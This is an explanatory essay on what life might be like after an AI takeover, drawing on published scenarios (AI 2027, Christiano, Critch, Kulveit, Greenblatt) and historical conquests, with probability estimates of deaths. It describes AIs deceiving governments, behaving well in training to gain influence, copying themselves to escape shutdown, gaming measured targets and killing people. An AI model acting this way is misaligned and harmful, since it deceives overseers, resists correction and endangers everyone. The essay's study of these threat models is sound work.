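The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. In some, no AI takes control, and in two others humanity dies out, but in several an AI rules over living people. A "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans alive, and they lament their fate, while a "benevolent dictator" enforces strict rules that most people approve of. Most of these rulers wish people well, but a misaligned AI might arrange people's lives in much the same way for different reasons.

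### A comfortable life that ends in 2030

In 2025 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, with several colleagues, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. In the ending where an American company keeps racing its Chinese rival, AIs take over and people live very well for a while.

The leading American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, get their governments to replace the two AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1. People believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the two AIs instead. By late 2029 robots do nearly all useful work. Leaders and managers keep their roles only for show, and everyone else collects a luxurious basic income. Most diseases have cures. People know that the AIs could overpower them, but they grow more trusting with every week that passes without an attack.

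By early 2030, robot factories fill their special zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months, then decides they are too much in its way. It infects nearly everyone with biological weapons that cause no symptoms at first, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains for later study or revival. In the years that follow, engineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in imitation offices and approve of everything that happens.

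People were alive in 2029 because the AIs were cautious. The American AI had thought an open coup too risky while people could still switch it off, and Consensus-1 waited a long time to be sure of winning. Once people could neither help nor stop it, it had no reason left to spare them. This is only one story, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the ending that seemed most plausible to them. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a year or two of kindness as proof that people are safe.

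For people to survive much longer than that, the AI would need a reason to spare them that didn't depend on their usefulness or their power to resist. The table compares six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Why the AI might spare people | What people still decide | Children, technology and space | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined to Earth or part of it | It cares slightly, or expects a reward | Their own laws and customs | Children until land runs short; no advanced chips; no leaving | The AI wants the land |
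| Guarded but otherwise free | It has bound itself not to harm them | Almost everything except AI and the worst weapons | Children; most technology; travel under watch | A successor drops the rule |
| Left behind | It wants only what is in space | Everything on Earth | Children; any technology; space until they reach what the AI owns | People build another AI |
| Governments keep their offices | Ruling through officials is easier, or people like it | Whatever the AI doesn't mind | Much as now, within hidden limits | The AI no longer needs officials |
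| Supported as dependants | It wants something close to human wellbeing | Their private lives, or less | Whatever the AI permits | Supplies stop, or the AI alters people |
| Partial defeat | Fighting on would lose it more | Everything within their share | All three, within agreed limits | The AI outgrows the bargain |

### Confined to Earth, or to part of it

On Cold Takes, Karnofsky mentions "containing" people as an alternative to killing them, but he doesn't describe life in containment. He suggests that several AIs with different aims might defeat humanity together and then divide the world among themselves, by fighting or by agreement. People might be left with whatever territory that agreement didn't cover.

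Inside it, people could probably choose their own laws, schools and religions, since none of these would affect the AIs. People could also keep most of today's machines and medicines. They probably couldn't launch rockets, because the AIs would be using the rest of the solar system, and a human colony out of sight would be a good place to build a rival AI.

People's lives after such a takeover would depend greatly on how much land the AIs left them. If the AIs took everything except Australia, eight billion people would live there at about 1,000 per square kilometre, nearly as crowded as Bangladesh, on land that is mostly dry. People now feed themselves by farming an area about six times the size of Australia, so they would depend on the AIs to send food or provide much better ways of growing it.

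A fixed territory would also eventually limit births. A population that grows by 1% a year is about 1,000 times larger after seven centuries. Birth rates are falling in most countries, so the AIs might never need to impose a limit, but they would have a motive to if that trend reversed.

The territory could also shrink without anyone deciding to kill its inhabitants. If the AIs took 1% of what remained each year, people would have 37% of the original area after a century and almost nothing after a thousand years. Native Americans lost about two thirds of their remaining land between 1887 and 1934, largely through laws that supporters said would benefit them. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might find a good reason for each small transfer.

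*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes a much harsher kind of containment. The AI uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases that bring down society. It confines the few survivors to managed environments. They have too few people and too little industry to threaten it, so it can keep them in a very small space and decide nearly everything for them.

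### Guarded against wars and new AIs

Matolcsi proposed rewarding simulated AIs that spare people, and the "approved behaviour" he would reward also describes what life after defeat might look like. The AI prevents new AIs and otherwise intervenes only as much as it must to keep humanity from wiping itself out. People have children, run their own affairs and go on trying to improve the Earth. Matolcsi doesn't ask the AI to make anyone happy, because he thinks it might get that wrong.

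He would give fewer planets for outcomes he thinks are worse. He would reduce the basic ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI had killed during the takeover, and add ten more for improvements to the Earth that the inhabitants didn't really object to. He would still give two planets if the AI permanently left only some people alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their brain scans and the copies had experiences like those of the originals.

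People would live similarly under Tegmark's "gatekeeper." In Conn's summary, it is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. People have plenty of helper robots, all slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people merge with machines, but technology never advances beyond a certain point. A misaligned AI could impose the same ban simply to avoid having a rival.

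An AI that intervened only to prevent human extinction could still allow terrible things. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed more than half a million people in about a hundred days, but it didn't endanger humanity as a whole, so such an AI would have let it happen. It would also tolerate dictators, as long as they didn't try to build an AI. An AI that banned all killing would protect people better, but it would have to watch them much more closely.

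Space travel would be hard to fit into such an arrangement. A guard with plenty of machines could send one along with every ship, so it might let people settle other planets under watch. An AI that wanted those planets would keep people on Earth. Matolcsi asks only for freedom on Earth for at least a billion years, which is roughly how long the planet will stay habitable without help as the Sun slowly brightens. People still here by then would need to move or get the AI to shade the planet.

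A promise to last a billion years has to be extraordinarily reliable. For the arrangement to have an even chance of surviving that long, the risk of its ending in any one year must be below:

ln 2 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.4 billion

If the risk of the AI breaking its promise to spare people were one in a million each year, the promise would have an even chance of lasting about 700,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. A risk that small would hardly matter to people alive at the time of the takeover, but it would matter to their descendants. The most likely cause of failure is probably that the AI replaces itself with a successor that interprets the promise differently. Forced labour is much less likely, because an AI able to guard everyone would have plenty of machines to do its work.

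### AIs that leave

An AI that mostly wanted resources in space might leave Earth with its machines. It would have to use Earth's factories first, so people would need to survive its early growth. After that, it would lose very little by starting again at a nearby star and leaving the Sun to people.

In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) tells the story of an AI that spreads through the material world as a kind of demigod and coexists peacefully with everyone else. He thinks it is perhaps more likely that such an AI would ignore people, as we ignore the bacteria in our gut. But it could still kill people by accident, just as a course of antibiotics kills gut bacteria in enormous numbers. Such accidents are less likely if the AI has gone to another star than if it remains on Earth.

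If the AI left Earth, the people who remained would have more freedom than in any other arrangement. Nobody would limit how many children they had or what they invented, and they could explore the solar system until they reached something the AI had claimed. They could also build another AI, and that one might not leave.

The AI that left would have some reason to prevent this, because a new AI on Earth could become its rival. It might wreck the chip factories before going or leave a guard behind, and people would then live under a gatekeeper after all. But the threat from a new AI would shrink with time. After a century of travel at close to the speed of light, the first AI could hold more than 10,000 stars, while any newcomer would start from one planet. An AI confident of that lead might not leave a guard, and a new AI would then be a danger mainly to people.

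Its departure could kill people too. By the time it left, AIs might be running the power stations, the water supply and the factories that make fertiliser. Roughly half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. If the AIs left without teaching people to run these systems, billions could starve within a year or two, even if the AI had never attacked anyone. An AI that cared slightly about people would need to hand them over slowly, which might delay it more than keeping the air breathable would.

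### Governments that keep their offices

An AI might seize power without announcing it. It could take control of the armed forces and officials' communications but leave presidents and parliaments in place. This would suit an AI that still needed human workers, because people are used to obeying their own governments. If the AI wanted forced labour, it could use human police to enforce it.

Life would go on much as before, and people would still make most decisions. Parliaments could change the school-leaving age or build a railway. They could also vote against something the AI slightly preferred, if letting them win helped to hide its control. People would run into limits only when they tried to do something that mattered a lot to the AI, such as closing its data centres or funding an independent space programme. The AI could then make the proposal fail in committee without anyone finding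 out why.

In *AI 2027*, people learn that they are obsolete, but officials still act as if they are in charge. When the robot economy runs out of space, the AI, Consensus-1, has little trouble getting their permission to expand into areas where people live. The officials stop being a check on the AI well before it kills them.

Tegmark's "protector god" is an AI that intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. Life under it would look the same as life under an AI that uses officials to manage people. Both would have working hospitals and contested elections, and people would have no obvious way to tell which kind of AI was behind them. But if the protector god wants people to feel in control, it has a lasting reason to keep up the pretence, whereas the other AI will have no such reason once robots can do the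 officials' job.

### Supported as dependants

An AI might openly support everyone, probably because a partly successful attempt at alignment left it with some care for people. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* also raises the possibility of such leftover care. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes mostly aligned AIs that want something like human flourishing, but want something different under extreme conditions.

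If an AI was willing to feed people, it could make them rich with only a tiny additional share of the Sun's energy. Americans use about 10,000 watts each, counting everything from cars to factories. Giving that much to eight billion people would take 80 trillion watts, or about one part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output. Just feeding them would take about a hundredth of that. Both amounts are too small to matter to an AI with collectors around the Sun, so whether people lived in luxury or in a zoo would depend on what the AI wanted for them.

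Tegmark's benevolent dictator is among the more luxurious scenarios. According to sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0*, the AI divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including religious sectors, a party sector and one where people grow their own food. Some rules, such as a ban on harming others, apply everywhere, and each sector adds its own. Anyone who breaks the rules goes to a prison sector for retraining, unless the AI imposes an instant death penalty. People choose where to live and how to spend their time, but they have no say in the universal rules and nobody to appeal to.

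Dependants could have children only if the AI agreed. In Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, an AI ends humanity without mistreating anyone. It treats people so well that they think themselves the luckiest generation ever, but it limits each couple to one child. If every couple had exactly one, each generation would be half the size of the last, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. About eight million would still be alive after 300 years, so this wouldn't count as extinction under Greenblatt's definition.

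People who relied on an AI for everything would also be very easy to kill. It would only have to stop sending food, which it might do if its aims changed or it went to war with another AI. The AI would be supporting these people because it didn't need their work, so they would be in little danger of forced labour.

The survivors might be in more danger from what the AI liked about them. An AI that liked to see people content might gradually breed people who were always content, like the creatures at the end of *AI 2027* that approve of everything. It might begin by choosing which couples could have a second child.

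### A partial defeat

An AI could also win only part of what it wanted. It might hold some territory and data centres that nobody dared to attack, or control enough weapons to veto any law that threatened it. People would decide everything else. They could have children as they liked and use whatever technology the two sides hadn't agreed to restrict.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, imagines a struggle of this kind. Three American companies are almost tied in the AI race, and the most dangerous AI expects its developers to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, allies with the leading Chinese AI, and later copies itself to cryptocurrency farms and small data centres around the world. But the American government transfers most of the developer's computing power to a company with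 a more trustworthy AI. The escaped AI then sees two ways to get what it wants: kill or disempower everyone, or make a deal with people.

A reader's comment under *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes the terms of a settlement. The escaped AI may use up to a quarter of the resources in space, and its Chinese ally up to half. People and their companies divide the rest through trade, and a ruling AI with a robot police force punishes anyone who takes more than their share. People would be free to leave Earth, but they would have lost three quarters of the resources in space. If "space" meant everything that Ord thinks is within reach, the remaining quarter would contain about 5 billion galaxies.

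Another reader doubts that ownership would mean much at this scale. This is the arrangement's weak point, because people would keep their quarter only as long as the ruling AI defended it. *AI 2027* explains how two sides that distrust each other might set up such an enforcer. They design a new AI together and gradually run it on each other's machines. Cheating becomes riskier over time, because the new AI soon runs on most of a cheat's own machines and searches for hidden data centres. This could work between two AIs that both understand the design. People would also have to understand it, and in the scenario their inspections didn't reveal that the joint AI was working against them.

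Some people might do better than others in a partial defeat. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare a rogue AI that works with America's enemies to Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital in 1521 with an army of mostly local allies. Tlaxcala, the most important of them, kept its local government under Spanish rule and received privileges that other cities didn't. But it too lost most of its people over the next century, largely to diseases the Spanish had brought.

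Matolcsi suggests terms that would be much better for people. If an AI wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task, he would reward it most for building a successor that shared human values and handing power to it. The successor would have to protect the old AI and leave it enough room for its task, and people would have the rest of the universe. An AI with unlimited ambitions would have no reason to accept this, and it would want to renegotiate any smaller settlement as it grew stronger.

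### What happened to people who survived conquest

Human conquerors have often let a defeated people live, but many of those spared have died anyway. In 1864 the US Army forced more than 8,000 Navajo to walk several hundred kilometres to Bosque Redondo, a reservation in eastern New Mexico. The army planned to feed them while they learned to live as settled farmers, but insects destroyed the corn, the river water made people ill and there was too little firewood. About 2,000 of them died in four years.

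Keeping the Navajo there was also expensive, and in 1868 the government signed a treaty that let them return to part of their homeland. The Navajo Nation now has about 400,000 members. An AI would be much less likely to choose a place with bad water by mistake. But confining people would take almost none of its resources, so it would be under no pressure to let them go.

The Herero, a cattle-herding people in what is now Namibia, had a protection treaty with Germany, but nobody was in a position to punish Germany for breaking it. Their leader signed the treaty in 1885. Over the next two decades settlers took much of their land and cattle, and in 1904 the Herero rebelled. German troops drove them into the desert, and the general in command ordered his men to shoot any who came back. Historians estimate that between half and four fifths of the Herero died. The government in Berlin eventually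 cancelled the order, and the army put the survivors in camps and made them work, for example on the railways.

Germany made the Herero's land a protectorate, massacred them, and put survivors to forced labour, all within about twenty years. An AI might do the same if it wanted the land it had left to people and they resisted. It would be less likely than Germany to stop killing because it needed workers, unless robots were still scarce.

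Some people prefer to compare AI's relationship to people with people's relationship to animals. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gathered estimates of what share of species die out when a much more capable species appears. They range from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of about 7%. So most species survive us, but many of the survivors are far less numerous than before. He warns that biological extinctions may have different causes from anything an AI would do.

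These comparisons are too gloomy in some ways. Settlers usually wanted the land people lived on, while a patient AI could find nearly everything it wanted elsewhere. Diseases spread by accident killed many conquered peoples, and an AI wouldn't carry any. It could also feed and house everyone much more easily than a nineteenth-century army could.

In other ways, comparisons with past conquests are too hopeful. Conquerors and conquered were equally intelligent, so the losers could learn the winners' language, argue in their courts and use their weapons. Some of the winners sympathised with them, and the winners' children sometimes thought differently about the conquest. Navajo people, for example, gained the vote and now run their own government and courts. People living under a superintelligent AI couldn't expect to catch up with it, and if it had fixed its aims for good, they couldn't wait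 for a kinder generation to replace it.

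## How people could lose power gradually without being attacked

People might come under the rule of AIs without being conquered, by handing over jobs and decisions one at a time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AIs filled all these roles better and more cheaply, that reason for treating people well would disappear, even if nobody had decided to treat them badly.

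### Work, taxes and ideas

Firms pay wages because they can't get the work done otherwise, and they make things people want because people have wages to spend. If an AI can do a bookkeeper's job for a hundredth of her salary, her employer will probably replace her or lose customers to firms that use the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. So the bookkeeper may lose her job to a colleague who uses an AI, and a few years later that colleague may lose his to an AI working alone.

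When this has happened in nearly every occupation, people no longer earn wages and lose most of their influence over what firms produce. More of the economy's output can then go to things that AI-run firms buy from each other, such as chips and power stations. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some human work may keep its value, because people go to concerts partly to see human performers. But without wages, audiences would need another source of income to buy tickets.

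Governments depend on people too. The United States government gets more than 80% of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, so it loses money when people can't work. It also needs officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated offices and a robot army wouldn't need their cooperation, and if it taxed AI companies, it could manage without taxing its citizens' wages.

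*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that live on oil revenue and have less reason to look after their people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens get free health care and pay no income tax, but they can't vote out the king, so they are a better example of comfort without power than of poverty. Norway also has a lot of oil money and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one long before it found the oil. But Norway's government still needs its people's work, so it doesn't show what happens when a government stops needing that work.

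Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. A community whose beliefs stopped it from growing food or raising children would die out, and its beliefs usually died with it. If AIs write most of the books, news and conversation, an ideology could spread even if it ruined everyone who held it, such as one teaching that people should make way for AIs. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of power starts with culture, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. Its evidence is the political effect of social media algorithms, which is disputed. When researchers altered the feeds of many thousands of Facebook users for three months around the 2020 American election, the users' political attitudes hardly changed.

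### How the losses reinforce each other

Suppose a country taxes AI companies lightly to attract them. Even at the low rate, the companies soon pay most of the country's taxes, so ministers listen to them more than to the unemployed. The companies' AIs write much of the news and report that the policy is a success, which is true by most published measures. A voter who has doubts asks an AI assistant that its developer has trained to keep customers happy, and after reading its answer she decides not to worry.

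No AI in this scenario seeks power, and each decision makes some sense to whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. Switching off any one AI would change very little, because a competitor would replace it.

People start out with the money, the votes and the cultural influence, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asks in his 2025 critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, why they wouldn't use each to protect the others. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that the feedback could easily go the other way, with losses in one area weakening people's influence in the others. Both directions seem possible, and the outcome probably depends on whether people lose a lot of influence in one area before they notice.

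### Measurable goals and AIs that seek influence

Christiano described two related ways of losing control in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first, AIs get better at improving whatever people can measure. A police force wants less crime, but it can measure only reported crime and how safe people feel. An AI can improve both figures by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. People notice and choose better measures, until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct.

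This could happen even if employers and governments still needed everyone. In Christiano's story, the police are trying to serve the public but have given their AI the wrong target, whereas in Kulveit's account they have less and less reason to serve the public. The two problems could easily occur together. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper" and expects people to get richer for a while as it happens.

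In the second part of the essay, some AIs do want influence. Training might produce them by accident, since an AI that wants influence has good reason to perform well in training and look harmless. Such an AI does better by behaving while people could still recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. Once people could no longer recover, many AIs would have the same reason to stop obeying, and they might do so at about the same time without having agreed on it. Christiano thinks a war or natural disaster would be the likely trigger. He also describes a bloodless version, in which generals give an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

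| Scenario | Why people lose influence | Do AIs seek power? | How people might die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing them | Not necessarily | They can't afford food, or nobody protects them |
| Measurable goals | AIs pursue poor stand-ins for what people want | No | Real dangers grow while the figures look good |
| Influence-seeking AIs | AIs stop obeying at around the same time | Yes | Essential systems break down, or AIs fight people |
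| Production web | Automated firms outcompete human-run ones | No | Industry uses up land, water and air |

### The production web

The last row comes from a story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the story, humanity goes extinct although nobody attacks anyone.

Critch's scenario begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Firms that let it manage their staff directly do better than firms that don't, so the practice spreads, and after some years most human workers have left with generous retirement packages. The automated firms trade mainly with each other, in a network Critch calls the production web. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do harm. By the time people agree that the firms' aims are incompatible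 with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them. People die as the firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes details of the story. The ending stays the same if engineers lose their jobs before managers, or if banks automate instead of falling behind. In one version, regulators demand better reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the business, so the strict ones have to relax theirs. He concludes that competition drives the process, whoever carries out each step.

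Critch's story has a weak point, because a fully automated firm could still serve its shareholders, who need oxygen to live. A firm that cut its pollution alone would lose, but shareholders as a group would gain from a rule that bound every firm. Governments made such a rule in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and competing manufacturers switched to substitutes. Governments have done much less well with carbon dioxide, which comes from nearly every industry. The loss of oxygen and farmland in Critch's story looks more like the carbon dioxide problem. Still, the danger would be far more immediate than climate change, and people would have years of warning.

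### Half of the economy, or a twentieth of one per cent

Suppose an economy doubles in size every year and people begin with half of its output. If their income then stays fixed, the economy is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times larger after ten years, and their share is:

0.5 / 1,024 ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05%

However, their income hasn't fallen. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well on a shrinking share, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A fixed income could lead to either, depending on prices.

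Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and spends $5,000 on food. If automated factories keep making clothes, medicines and machines cheaper, the household can buy far more of them every year. But growing food takes land, water and energy, which AI-run firms also want. If their demand doubled the price of food every year, the household's food would cost $40,000 a year after three years and $80,000 after four. Its members could starve even if manufactured goods cost almost nothing. Looking for work might not help, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food. But food would get cheaper if better farming or synthetic food outpaced the demand for land.

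Owning land would protect the household better, as long as the law let it keep the land. Suppose it has a small farm worth $100,000 and pays a 1% property tax, which is $1,000 at first. If the farm's value also doubles every year, the tax reaches $64,000 after six years, more than the household's whole income, so it sells the farm for $6.4 million. If it keeps the money as cash and food prices keep doubling, the money buys food for about four years.

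A government could prevent this by exempting family farms or handing out food, but someone would have to make it do so. Landowners also rely on police and courts to keep trespassers out. If robots do the policing, a title deed protects them only as far as whoever commands the robots is willing to enforce it.

If people instead owned half of the economy's capital and kept that share, their income after ten years would be 1,024 times what it was at the start, so they could pay 1,024 times as much for food. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises an argument that everyone's capital would grow at the same rate because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. If they kept that share while total wealth grew 1,024-fold, they would own some 20 times all the wealth that exists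 today. But that figure is for the group as a whole, and anyone in it who started with no wealth would still have none.

People would also have to save to keep a constant share of wealth. If they start with half and spend a tenth of their wealth each year while AI-run firms reinvest everything, their share falls to about 26% after ten years and 0.5% after fifty. They would still get richer every year, so this would be only relative disempowerment.

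Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think full automation would probably leave the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors owning nearly everything. Until now, extra tools have been worth less when there weren't enough workers to use them, which limited how fast the rich could pull ahead, but robots would supply the missing labor. Most people would then depend on tax-funded support or charity, though some humans would still be in charge.

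### Whether owners and voters could keep control

Davidson thinks this concentration of power is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs earn wages, competition between them might push wages down to the price of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and share out the money. He sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own property, since a person can let an AI invest for her without supervision and keep the profits.

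Kulveit replied that index funds and taxes both rely on the state to enforce them, so more would depend on the state than today. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. Kulveit also doubts that owning something on paper means controlling it. For example, Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it.

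They disagree similarly about leaders. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people at the top of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AIs were aligned. These leaders could ask truthful AIs what was coming and agree among themselves to stop it. Kulveit answers that people nominally in charge of an institution often serve it more than they control it. An AI aligned with the institution would keep it running while officials signed whatever the AI gave them. An AI loyal to a president personally would avoid that problem, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

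Leaders might also give up control knowingly. Kulveit's co-author suggests that some would accept a hundred years of wealth and power even if their AIs took over afterward and did as they pleased. This seems plausible because politicians already put off problems that will arrive after they retire.

Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He tried to make the best case against this view by imagining AIs that don't seek power but keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes, while their owners compete for the rest and come to believe this is fine. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely. He also expected power to be concentrated in few enough hands to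 make coordination easier.

### Whether people would survive

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align each AI with its user. He thinks people probably wouldn't survive it for long. Davidson finds deaths on that scale harder to believe than a wasted future, because everyone would have an extremely strong reason to prevent them, and reasonably well-aligned AIs would obey an instruction to keep people alive.

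One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that even terrible governments have rarely starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and he thinks this is because the governments needed them. But being needed doesn't reliably protect people. The Khmer Rouge depended on farm labour and still caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's people. People can also be supported when their work isn't needed. Rich countries spend around 8% of their national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working. Pensioners can vote, though, and they have working children who expect to grow old. If everyone had stopped working, nobody with economic power would have those children's reason to support them.

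Gradual disempowerment has one advantage over a violent takeover for human survival. AIs that gained control by being useful would not need to win a war, and their developers may have trained them not to hurt people. The danger would come later, if competition ruled out slower or cleaner industry. People would then depend on AI-run firms or states reaching some agreement, and would no longer have the influence to bring one about.

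### Whether people could take power back

Slow changes give people time to respond. Davidson thinks people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and he would leave most of the work on it until then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, so the loss of power could take a different course or reverse. He also thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the prospect of very powerful AI, and not only from the AI itself.

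People probably wouldn't lose power gradually without resisting. But resistance can fail, and a serious conflict over automation could kill many people who would otherwise have lived comfortably. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their government to shut down the automated firms, but it can't do so without starting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained how people might lose the chance to reverse course. He described a case where people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs could stop them from trying. Almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose going back.

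*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A country could meet the first condition for decades without meeting the second. If enough engineers still knew how to run the power grid by hand, its parliament could vote to switch the AIs off and most people would survive the winter. Thirty years later, if those engineers had died and nobody had been trained to replace them, the same vote would cut off the water supply. Keeping some people trained and some older equipment working would preserve the option of switching the AIs off, but a country under competitive pressure would be tempted to save the money.

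A commenter on Davidson's critique objected to Kulveit's British example because the history of kings suggests that those who lose power rarely give it up quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to those two. By analogy, AIs might have to overpower a few governments before the rest surrendered peacefully, which would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

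### Whether an unintended loss counts as a defeat

A gradual loss of control can count as a defeat even if nobody intends it, because defeat depends only on who ends up making the decisions. Such a loss isn't a takeover in Greenblatt's sense, since no AI seizes anything.

People could lose power gradually even if misaligned AIs aren't responsible. If AIs keep most of what they produce for purposes their developers would reject, as in Davidson's story, they are misaligned even though none of them planned to rule. The police AI that hides crimes is also misaligned in this sense. But if every AI does what its developer wanted, and competition between them still leaves people with no important decisions to make, humanity has lost to AIs that weren't misaligned. If a few hundred owners still give the orders, AIs haven't defeated humanity, although nearly everyone has lost power.

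Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that the problem would go away if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Companies are trying to build the first kind of AI because that is what customers will pay for.

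## How likely each outcome is, and how much the difference matters

No AI has ever taken over the world, so every published probability is a personal judgement. Some of these judgements are about how many people would die if AIs took over, while others are about whether AI will kill everyone, which also depends on how likely a takeover is.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10% chance of extinction could mean a 40% chance of takeover and a one in four chance that a takeover kills everyone. It could also mean an 11% chance of a takeover that would almost certainly kill everyone. People with these two views would give the same estimate of extinction, but they disagree widely about how likely a takeover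 is to kill everyone. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also thinks 10% is not unreasonable, but he adds that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Christiano's figures

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%. If AIs do take over, the chance that most people die is then:

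11% / 22% = 50%

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he similarly said the chance of billions of deaths was more like 50% than 99%. By "most" he means more than half, so this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. The 11% covers only the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete, while the 22% has no time limit, but he thinks almost all the risk of takeover falls within those ten years.

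Christiano told readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure. He might say 33% one day and 66% another.

Most of the bad futures he considered don't involve mass death. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. Nine of those 20 percentage points came from causes other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war. The other 26 points of the 46 cover futures in which most people are alive, but AIs rule them or humanity has ruined its prospects in some other way.

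In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes a newer statement in which Christiano warns of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. This warning is about takeover, so it gives no reason to change the 50% estimate.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research contain a more detailed estimate. All of his figures assume that a takeover has happened.

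1. **Industrial expansion.** He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that a small motive fails to protect them about 20% of the time. That gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which he rounds to 70%. Some AIs would have a strong motive, which lowers the failure rate to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Others wouldn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
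2. **Active motives.** He adds a 4% chance that the AI causes extinction because it wants people dead or changed into something else.
3. **The takeover itself.** If industry doesn't kill everyone, he expects the struggle for power to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

He doesn't explain the 15% in the first step. It probably comes from the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, which is also 15%. He thinks everyone would die in that case.

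If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is:

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22

Greenblatt says about 25%, which is close enough for guesses this rough. He then says that around 35% of people die in the futures without extinction, again without showing how he got there. His other figures imply that industry kills about 16% of people in those futures, the takeover 21% and active motives 3%. Combining them gives 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36, so his 35% is consistent with the rest. The expected share of people who die is then:

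25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

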